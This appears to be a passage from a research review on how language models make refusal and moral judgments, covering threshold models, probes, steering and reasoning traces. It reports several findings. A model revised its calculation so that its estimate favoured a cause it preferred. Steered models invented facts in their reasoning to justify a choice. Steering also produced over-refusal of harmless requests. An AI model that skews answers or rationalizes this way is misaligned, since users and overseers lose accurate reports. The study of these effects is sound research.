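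*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A "yes" can reflect approval, a preference for the word "yes" or a preference for the option printed first. Huang separated these by posing 20 moral dilemmas in opposite forms ("do you approve?" and "do you oppose?"), reversing the order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, had almost no preference for either word but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever its label.

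Models could usually avoid the problem by stating their decision in their own words. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of these decisions, which also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (typically 0.87). Much of the inconsistency therefore arose when models turned a fairly stable judgment into a "yes" or "no".

### One tendency and one threshold

Apart from chance and grading errors, a single mechanism with no arbiter could produce most of these effects. Suppose a model has one graded tendency to refuse, with a score that gives the probability of refusal by the earlier formula, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)). This score, the margin, is 0 when refusing and complying are equally likely and positive when refusing is more likely.

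Now suppose that a rewording makes every request look a little more innocent and lowers its margin by 1. The middle columns show how many of 100 prompts the model would refuse before and after, and the last column shows how often five runs of the original prompt would disagree:

| Original margin | Refused before | Refused after | Five runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 38 | 90% |
| 2 | 88 | 73 | 47% |
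| 4 | 98 | 95 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0.2% |

The same shift removes 24 refusals at a margin of 0.5 but only 3 at a margin of 4. At temperature 0, it switches every prompt with a margin of 0.5 to compliance and none with a margin of 4.

This is enough to produce a cluster of borderline prompts. In a hypothetical set of 1,600 prompts, with 100 at each whole-number margin from −1 to 14, the model would refuse 89% on average. If it answered each prompt five times at temperature 1, about 334 prompts (21%) would get mixed answers, and 299 of those would have margins between −1 and 2. The other 79% of prompts would get the same answer all five times. This resembles Larsen's data, in which most prompts always got the same label and a minority changed often, even though the example doesn't treat borderline prompts as a special class.

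Lowering the temperature to 0.3 multiplies every margin by 3.3 and cuts the share of mixed answers to 8%. Larsen's flip rates also fell, to between 10% and 18%. At temperature 0 the example predicts no flips, so any observed would have to come from rounding, the judge or some other source. The example also treats each answer as a single random draw between "Sorry" and "Sure". A longer reply involves more draws that can change its course.

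The kinds of request that get inconsistent answers fit this account. Larsen classed 89% of 112 copyright requests as unstable, and the models complied with 46% of them. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Prompts with obvious danger words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others. Requests whose harm is debatable seem to lie near the threshold, while plainly harmful ones seem to lie far beyond it.

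Huang tested the idea more directly by estimating each model's view of a dilemma from numerical ratings and fitting

P(choose an option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(stance ± push) ÷ width))

Here the push is the effect of the answer format, and the width sets how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. When a model had a firm view, it answered the opposite questions consistently, but when it was nearly undecided its answers conflicted, always in the same direction. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, similarly conclude from choices between investments that an option's position changes choices only near indifference. When the two options were identical, position largely decided the choices of most models, including Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the paper's scores for clearly better options average over both orders, so they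 can't show whether position affected those choices too.

Kucherenko and colleagues also suggest that their prompts were close to the refusal threshold and that adding the legal role moved them past it. Gemma 4 refused almost none of 1,652 paragraphs from real court judgments, with or without the role, as expected if those paragraphs were far from its threshold. Llama's refusals of the same paragraphs in English rose from 19% to 69% with the role, although the role had raised its refusals of the benchmark prompts only from 7% to 13%. The threshold account can explain this if many court paragraphs were just short of refusal, or if the role had a stronger effect when combined with descriptions of crimes. We can't choose between these explanations without a separate measure of how close each paragraph was to the threshold.

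### Why consistency does not reveal the regime

A model can answer consistently because the margins between its options are large or because rewording barely changes them. Huang's fits distinguish these cases. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet the answer format hardly affected it. Gemini 3 Flash looked just as consistent on average, but only three dilemmas were close enough to a tie for a bias to show. The fit suggested that it had two sizeable biases that cancelled each other out.

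Neither kind of steadiness shows whether a judgment was stored or recomputed. A stored refusal to give bomb-making instructions, with a margin of 8, would stay the same under almost any paraphrase, while one weakly tied to the word "kill", with a margin of 0.5, would often flip. A recomputed judgment about stopping the ventilator program should stay the same in every paraphrase that mentions the patient. But a small error in weighing benefits against harms could reverse a recomputed judgment if the benefits only just outweighed the harms.

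Written reasoning adds another source of variation, since two runs may reason differently about the same prompt. To isolate this variation, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. But variation in a model's reasoning does not show whether the model is recomputing its judgment or producing stored responses after different reasoning.

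Both low and high flip rates across paraphrases are therefore compatible with either kind of value. To distinguish stored from recomputed values, a test has to change the facts as well as the wording.

### What arbitration has to add

In the threshold account, both wording and facts can move the margin. Suppose that changing "stop" to "kill" raises the margin by 2 and adding the patient raises it by 3. From a margin of −1, the word change alone raises the chance of refusal from 27% to 73%, and the patient alone raises it to 88%. From −4, the same changes raise it from 2% to 12% and 27%, respectively. Both effects are smaller in percentage points, but they are still 2 and 3 on the margin scale. Changing the width or the temperature would rescale both by the same factor and so preserve their ratio.

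Under arbitration, the ratio between the effect of changing the word and the effect of adding the patient should change with the arbitration weight. In the earlier invented example, with a weight of 0.3, changing the word moves the margin by 2.8 and adding the patient moves it by 1.8. With a weight of 0.9, changing the word moves it by 1.3 and adding the patient moves it by 5.1.

The comparison has to use the same pair of changes under different conditions, because the threshold account already allows wording to matter more for some requests than for others. It also has to use margins, since percentages can move in opposite directions just because one of them is already close to 100. If a defender of the threshold account replied that reasoning or higher stakes weaken the effect of wording and strengthen the effect of facts, that would concede the arbitration hypothesis's main claim, that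 something adjusts the balance between the two. Researchers would still need to identify that influence in advance and show that it acts inside the model. If higher stakes, greater uncertainty and more time to reason all left the ratio unchanged, a single threshold would be the better explanation.

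## Evidence for stored evaluations inside models

Researchers infer a model's margin from its answers. If training stores evaluations in the weights, the activations should also show traces of them. Several teams looked for these traces in 2026 and found internal directions that track which tasks a model favours, which values it expresses and whether it is about to refuse. None of these findings shows that a model retrieved an evaluation instead of working it out from the prompt.

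### A scale fitted to choices between tasks

The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma-3-27B is the most closely studied of these. The team drew the pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including competition mathematics, real chatbot requests and harmful requests, and turned the model's choices into scores with a Thurstonian model. It assumes that a task's appeal varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ:

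P(choose task 1 over task 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. In an invented example, if two tasks' averages differ by 1 and each task has a spread of 0.7, the model picks the more appealing task about 84% of the time.

The probe's correlation with the scores of new tasks was 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. When the probe was tested on a whole topic left out of its fitting, such as fiction, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872.

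A probe could predict choices this well without detecting a preference. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the example of a model that represents a task as a maths problem. If the model tends to choose maths problems, the probe can succeed by detecting the topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a separate network that summarizes a text's content as a list of numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted choices better than the probe on the encoder did, and their advantage was larger on unfamiliar topics.

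A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes what the model should prefer. Adding an instruction such as "you adore cheese" changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In another test, the team changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt, from a love of some subject to a dislike of it. The probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that detected only the topic of the task could not have produced these results.

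Steering moved Gemma's choices across nearly the full range, and it worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering on only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. The same method barely worked on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, a steering strength that worked on Gemma changed the probability of Qwen's choices by at most 0.06, and much stronger steering changed it by at most 0.17. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. A direction can therefore predict a model's preferences well even when steering along it has little effect on the model's choices.

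### The same scale under an evil persona

If training had stored "harmful requests are bad" as a fixed position on this scale, the position should stay the same whatever character the model plays. Gilg and colleagues tested this with 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless task on the same topic. For each task, they inserted a reply that carried out the request, as if the model had written it, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The difference between harmful and harmless tasks was −4.52 under the assistant persona and +1.15 under the evil one. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse.

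When a model reuses one scale for its evaluations but the readings depend on context, the evaluations are hard to classify as either stored or recomputed. Either of two processes would reverse the sign of the reading for a cruel character. Training may have stored a separate set of likes and dislikes for each kind of character, and the prompt may select among them. Or the network may work out what a cruel character would want from this particular task.

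The reversal was also limited to Gemma, and to the end of the inserted reply. At the end of the user's request on Gemma, and at both points on Qwen, the evil persona brought harmful and harmless tasks closer together without reversing their order. The Gemma probe also separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations, and a compulsive-liar persona reversed this to −1.84. However, an instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's ranking of true and false statements, so a reversal alone doesn't prove that a probe measures preferences.

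The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. Although that is weak, a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have had a negative correlation with the evil persona's. The team found the same kind of transfer between every pair of the seven personas they compared.

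Probes transferred less reliably when the persona came from training rather than a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe carried over to characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's preferences. A model may reuse an existing scale when prompted, while further training can build a partly new one.

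### What a probe or a steering result can establish

Suppose a probe gives a low score to a request to stop the program that runs a ventilator. One network might have predicted that stopping the program would stop the ventilator and leave the patient unable to breathe, and judged that outcome terrible. Another might have learned during training to associate ventilators and patients with caution. The probe reads only the result of the computation, so it could give the same score in both cases.

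Steering shows that later parts of the network respond to a direction, but not what normally sets the value along it. Similarly, if someone warms a thermostat with their hand and the heating switches off, we learn that the heating depends on the thermostat, but not what usually warms the room.

Steering also doesn't show that the model needs the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, even when they removed it at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with as few as 75% staying the same. The team's simplest interpretation is that the choice depends on many directions, so this one isn't necessary. They also mention that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter, but that is hard to reconcile with the effect of removing random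 ones.

Removing Gemma's preference direction had almost no effect. This is an important difference from the research on rats, in which damage to one brain region prevented habits but spared goal-directed control.

The team found information about the model's choice at the token that ends the user's message, before the reply begins. They ran the model on a prompt with its two tasks in reverse order, copied the activations at that token, and pasted them into a run on the original prompt. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a follow-up on 200 prompts, the rate was 84% when both prompts contained the same tasks and 31% when the tasks were unrelated. The token therefore seems to carry both a position, such as "choose the second option", and information about the preferred task.

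When Gilg and colleagues say that this token stores the choice, they mean that it holds the choice during a single answer. The network has just computed the choice and placed it where later layers can use it. An evaluation that training fixed in the weights would be stored in a different sense, and copying activations can't detect that kind of storage.

### Trained values and instructed values

A model may express a value because training made it likely to, or because it was prompted to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* whether the same internal mechanisms produce both. They used 26,334 questions from real users and ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence and power. Models answered the questions both with no special instructions and with instructions to prioritize a value. For each condition, the team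 subtracted the average activations for answers that did not express the value from the average for answers that did. This gave an "intrinsic" vector and a "prompted" vector for each value.

To isolate what belongs only to the intrinsic vector, the team removed its overlap with the prompted one:

intrinsic-only part = intrinsic − (intrinsic · prompted ÷ prompted · prompted) × prompted

For example, if the intrinsic vector were (3, 1) and the prompted vector (4, 0), the overlap would be (3, 0) and the intrinsic-only part (0, 1).

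The intrinsic and prompted vectors pointed in partly the same direction at every layer, and some neurons contributed to both. Steering with either vector strengthened the value in the model's answers, but the prompted vector was more effective. The part found only in the intrinsic vector made the wording more varied, while the part found only in the prompted vector made the model follow instructions more closely, even in an unrelated translation task.

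The study separates values by where they came from but does not show how the model applied them. Intrinsic values therefore may not correspond to stored evaluations, or prompted values to recomputed ones, although the single-pass mapping does predict that trained dispositions and the use of the prompt will be partly separable. An instruction to value tradition gives the model no new facts to weigh, and the model may follow it as automatically as it follows a trained habit of refusing. An answer given without special instructions may depend on a careful reading of the user's situation.

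The timing of the measurements is also a problem, because the team averaged the activations over the whole answer. The vectors may therefore partly reflect how a text about benevolence differs from other texts. The steering results show that the vectors affect what the model writes, but they don't show that the model used a value before it began writing.

### More than one direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controlled refusals of harmful requests, which made refusal look like a simple reflex. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of refusals. Their 11 sets of prompts included dangerous requests, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

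Each set produced its own direction. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for vague or impossible requests. The safety direction didn't account for every refusal, because without it the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

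Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared, along with features specific to certain kinds.

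The experiment doesn't support treating the shared core as a stored reflex and the specific features as the model's reasons. The team read the features just before the reply began, when the refusal was probably already determined. By then, a refusal triggered by the word "kill" and one based on the danger to a patient could both involve the same core. It would be more useful to compare mistaken and justified refusals earlier in the network, where the processes behind them might still differ.

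### Whether measured preferences govern conduct

A preference that appeared only when researchers asked about it would have little practical importance. Economists have a way of making the question precise, which is to describe a preference with a few numbers and see whether the same numbers explain choices elsewhere. Buchanan and Foster did this for attitudes to risk in twelve models. One simple formula of this kind is

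value of an investment = expected return − k × variance

where k measures dislike of risk. One of their example choices is between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. By this formula the investments are worth 0.05 − 0.01k and 0.12 − 0.04k, so a model prefers the safer one if k is above about 2.3.

All twelve models were risk-averse to varying degrees. They ranked investments consistently, and their responses changed smoothly with returns and risks. The strength of their preferences was less stable, since adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

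Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Training can therefore fix a number like k in the weights. The model must still combine that number with the returns and risks in the prompt, so by the definitions used here its evaluation of each investment is recomputed, even though its risk aversion is stored. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning, but their answers still followed the figures in the prompt. This result also counts against the chain-of-thought mapping.

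Preferences about fairness depended much more on the setting. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, had open models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot prevent an unequal split. The team described the first player's preferences with the formula

value of offering a share p = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

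α is the penalty for keeping more than half, and β for giving away more than half. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an equal split is worth 0.5, so an equal split is better whenever α is above 0.5. The estimated α was about 1.5 for Mistral Small 3.1, compared with about 0.4 for people in earlier experiments. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing.

Rewording the problem changed the offers, so these estimates may not measure a stored taste for equality, even though they appear to. Mistral Small 3.1 suggested offering almost nothing when it advised the first player, but offered about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and told it to take that player's role. When the team presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, models generally became more self-interested, and offers from the two Llama 4 models fell to zero.

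Cook and colleagues think the trading version worked partly because it steered models away from what they had learned from research on the dictator game. This suggests that some of the original fairness was a learned response to a familiar game. But the trading version also changed facts that matter to fairness. A trader has little reason to give an institutional buyer a discount, and a good adviser may put the client first. So a model that judged each case on its merits could also share equally in the game and offer nothing in the market.

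*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between standard preference tests and strategic games. Models appeared to care considerably about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the tests, but less in the games. Researchers therefore can't assume that a preference measured in one setting will carry over to another.

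Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences carry over to ordinary work in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). Five frontier models stated which they preferred in every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which recipient to support. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when it involved recipients they liked less.

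The team then told the models that a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, preferences had no significant effect, but the team tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small one.

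This is roughly what we would expect if the preferences were learned associations, which Slama and colleagues consider likely. An association with a recipient's name can directly affect advice about that recipient. It affects reading accuracy only if the model connects a correct answer to a donation and the donation to a preferred recipient. Using such a chain of consequences is characteristic of model-based control. However, training models to be helpful could produce the same result by making them try equally hard whoever benefits. The team also kept written reasoning to a minimum, which may have made it harder for models to act on the consequences.

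The result was different when models had more room to reason and the questions had no known answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million.

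Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. The correlation between GPT-5.5's selection rates and its stated preferences was 0.82, but it fell to 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flipping tool. Across models, more reasoning reduced this bias towards preferred activities. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so preferences may affect longer tasks in some circumstances.

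Stored likes and dislikes alone could explain the random choices, but not the giraffe estimates. Claude's preference for good causes may be fixed in its weights, but the user's threshold appears only in the prompt, so to favour the good cause, Claude had to work out which estimates would benefit it.

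## Whether a choice is settled before the written reasoning

When a reasoning model writes several paragraphs about a request and then refuses it, the refusal could come from that reasoning. The network could also have settled on refusing by the time it finished reading the prompt, in which case the paragraphs only explain the choice. The chain-of-thought mapping holds only if the reasoning affects the choice, because reasoning can't recompute a judgment that is already final. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether a model refuses can depend on which chain of thought it happens to write. But a study of tool-use decisions found that a probe can usually predict the choice before the model writes anything.

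### Sampling the reasoning, then the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues gathered 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five benchmarks. They added 500 more borderline requests for this experiment because GPT-OSS-20B in particular refused so many of the originals. Each of four models wrote five chains of thought for every prompt. The team then sampled five final answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt from each model. Another model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance) without seeing the reasoning.

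The design is nested, since five answers share each chain and five chains share each prompt. The team could therefore measure how much the outcomes vary at two levels:

spread given the prompt = standard deviation of all 25 scores

spread given the chain = standard deviation of the 5 scores from one chain, averaged over the 5 chains

Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer after one chain scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The spread given the prompt is 0.5 and the spread given the chain is 0, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. Averaged over prompts, the results were:

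| Model | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the chain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this reduction would appear even if the reasoning made no difference, because small groups of answers tend to have less spread. If one answer in 25 complies by chance and the rest refuse, the spread given the prompt is 0.20, but the average spread within groups of five is 0.08, which is 59% lower. If every answer is a fair coin toss, the reduction is about 12%. The averages for the first three models therefore don't show how much the reasoning mattered.

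GPT-OSS-20B's reduction is too large for this explanation. Each model also had some prompts on which answers from the same chain agreed almost perfectly while the chains disagreed with one another. If the answers were independent coin tosses, the chance of all five answers agreeing within each of five chains would be about one in a million.

All 25 runs of a prompt start from the same activations, apart from rounding. If the runs end differently, the difference must come from the tokens sampled afterwards, so the choice for that prompt was not settled before the reasoning began. But identical answers don't prove that the choice was settled beforehand, because a model could reason its way to the same answer every time.

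### When the first sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues wanted to find where in the chain the outcome forms, so they chose prompts on which the chain seemed to fully determine the outcome (a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the chain). For each of two models, they took 32 such prompts, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut.

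In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread shrank gradually throughout the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence.

The team then made the Llama model begin its reasoning with sentences taken from its own earlier chains, and sampled 15 completions for each. One prompt asked for a hoax website that would cause panic. The average score was 0.00 when the reasoning began with "the user is asking me to create" the site, and 0.60 when it began with "I need to create" it. For a request about identity theft, two similar openings gave 0.00 and 0.98. In the published examples, openings that mentioned someone asking never averaged above 0.07, while openings in which the model took on the task directly averaged between 0.18 and 0.99. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same larger DeepSeek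 model.

Neither kind of opening adds a fact about the request, which stays in the context, so a judgment recomputed from the facts should not depend on which opening is used. It seems more likely that the first sentence cues one of two stored responses and the rest of the reasoning follows from it. An opening might also lead the model to misread who wants the material and why, in which case the model could weigh the consequences properly but from wrong assumptions.

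The result covers only selected prompts, in two models that learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that such imitation may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, but it is also more than twice the size of the other two models, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

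### Tool choices before the first word of reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different choice, between calling an external tool, such as a weather service, and replying in text. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks and fitted probes to the activations at several points, from just before the first reasoning token to the end of the chain of thought.

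Each probe's score is how often it ranked a case in which the model called a tool above one in which it did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four pairs of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The score dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. Agreement was lower in GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose refusals formed gradually.

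The team also steered the models by adding or subtracting the difference between their average activations before tool calls and before text replies. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

When steering reversed a decision, the reasoning often justified the new one. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it noted the same problem but reasoned that it should use the tool anyway, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, their classifications agreed for 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B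 call a tool. In 53 of those, they judged that the reasoning had invented facts, settings or intentions to support the call.

This shows that a chain of thought can rationalize a choice that came from elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the *early* leaning controls the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering could have acted during the reasoning or on the final decision. The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that it did. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards calling a tool flipped 62% of decisions when the model reasoned and 29% when it did not. Reasoning should not have made the choice easier to change if the choice was final before the reasoning began.

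Probes predict a model's answer in advance more accurately on tasks that don't need written reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five ordinary chat models yes-or-no questions and asked them to think step by step. Probes on the activations just before the reasoning scored at least 0.99 on questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning changed the models' accuracy on the social questions by less than three percentage points, but it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%.

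Of these tasks, the social questions are the closest to a moral judgment, so it matters that their answers were so easy to predict early. But an answer that can be predicted early can still change. Cox and colleagues also asked models whether statements about history contained anachronisms, and probes could predict those answers almost perfectly. When they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the correct answers flipped in every model.

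On harder problems, models often have no clear answer at first. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked three reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, through problems in mathematics, logic and science. In most chains of reasoning, the model went from having no preferred answer to its final one within a single sentence. That sentence usually came well before the end, but its position varied greatly between model families.

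### How both findings can hold

A probe that reads the end of the prompt gives the same score to every run of that prompt. Its scores can distinguish between prompts, but they can't predict which of two runs of the same prompt will end in a refusal. The nested design compares runs of the same prompt rather than different prompts.

Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts and always complies with another 45. On the remaining ten, half of its chains lead to refusal and half to compliance, and each chain fully determines the answer. A probe that predicted these rates perfectly before the reasoning would score 0.995, even though its predictions on the last ten prompts would be no better than chance. With five chains per prompt, the average spread would be about 0.043 with the prompt fixed and 0 with the chain also fixed. GPT-OSS-20B's measured spreads were 0.045 and 0.003. Near-perfect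 prediction is therefore compatible with the reasoning fully determining the choice on a minority of prompts.

The two studies also sampled different parts of this range. Esakkiraja and colleagues used whole benchmarks, in which the right choice is often plain from the prompt, for example because no suitable tool exists. Yamaguchi and colleagues added borderline requests to the nested experiment. For the sentence-by-sentence analysis, they kept only prompts whose outcome varied between chains, which would have excluded any prompt with a strong early leaning. The early collapse in the Llama model and the gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B therefore show how the models handle difficult requests, not most requests.

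The threshold account predicts this pattern without assuming an arbiter, because a chance difference in the opening sentence can change the outcome only when the margin is close to zero.

### Probing refusal before the reasoning

So far, we have compared refusals with tool calls. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) removed that difference by probing refusal itself in four open reasoning models, two of which, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, were also in the nested study. The team generated one answer to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts and determined whether it was a refusal by a vote of four classifiers.

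Probes that read the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted the outcome with scores between 0.84 and 0.95. The team assessed harmful and harmless prompts separately, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two apart. A classifier given only the text of that first token did little better than chance. When the team probed the prompt itself, the signal was weak through most of the text and rose sharply near the end.

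The probes still made errors, with accuracy between 76% and 88% when refusals and compliances are weighted equally. The example of 100 prompts suggests that these errors should fall on borderline requests, but the study can't show whether they did because it has only one answer per prompt.

Ri and colleagues also cut chains at 20%, 40% and later points, and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as

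4 × share refused × (1 − share refused)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. By the 20% mark the average was already below 0.2, about what a split of 95 to 5 would give. They conclude that the reasoning mostly completes a course set at the start. But the first fifth of a chain includes its opening sentence, so the measurement doesn't show that the course was set *before* the reasoning. A more direct comparison switched the reasoning off altogether, and the majority answer stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. The remaining prompts leave room for reasoning to matter.

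Apparent changes of mind in the written reasoning usually had no detectable effect on the answer. The team found places where the reasoning switched between arguing for refusal and arguing for compliance, and sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text argued, so genuine deliberation seems rare but not absent.

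An early leaning towards refusal may also disappear before the model answers. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the chains of thought of reasoning models with weak safety training. The probe's score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then fell abruptly in the last few tokens before the models complied. The team had trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary chat, so it may have measured recognition of harm more than a leaning to refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the safety loss in reasoning models appears only when their chain of thought is on.

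### Why an early choice need not be a stored one

Even if a refusal is settled before the first word of reasoning, it may not come from a stored evaluation. Under the single-pass mapping, the network can combine facts while it reads the prompt. If a user asks how to stop a program and mentions the ventilator three sentences later, the network may have connected the two and moved towards a warning by the last token of the prompt. A probe could then predict the warning almost perfectly, even though the network had recomputed the judgment from the facts.

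In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced how the choice to call a tool forms in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. They built pairs of coding requests that differed only in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", which determined whether the model's first token opened a tool call. They then copied activations from one prompt in each pair into the other, layer by layer. In early layers, the verb's effect was located at the verb's own position. In later layers, it moved to the last position of the prompt, and at layer 24, copying the activations at that position alone restored the tool call every time.

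The template that showed how to format a tool call also created a strong tendency to make one, and the tool's description made that tendency sensitive to the wording of the request. The network therefore combined several parts of the prompt to make the choice before it wrote anything. This timing is compatible with either a stored or a recomputed value, because training may simply have taught the model to treat "discuss" as a sign that no tool is needed.

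Models can also carry out extra steps without writing them down, so a model that appears to have decided without thinking may have done some unwritten reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics questions immediately. Putting meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* found that two open models use such filler to work on the question. When the researchers moved cached results at the filler positions from one example to another, the answers swapped as well.

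An early probe may also be detecting something other than a decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) could predict from activations whether a task *needed* a tool, with scores of 0.89 to 0.96. The signal remained strong even when an instruction to reason before acting had cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool-calling performance from 79.5% to 31.2%, so the activations contained information that the model did not act on. Similarly, a probe that predicts refusals might be detecting that a request is dangerous, and a model could use that information whether its refusals are stored or recomputed.

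A probe can also pick up the words that are about to appear. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, read the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. Their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while a matching probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and kind of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the candidate, so the result is not general. But it suggests another explanation for the early refusal signal. If activations before the reasoning show which opening sentence is likely, and the opening settles the outcome, a probe could predict refusals before the network has made any decision.

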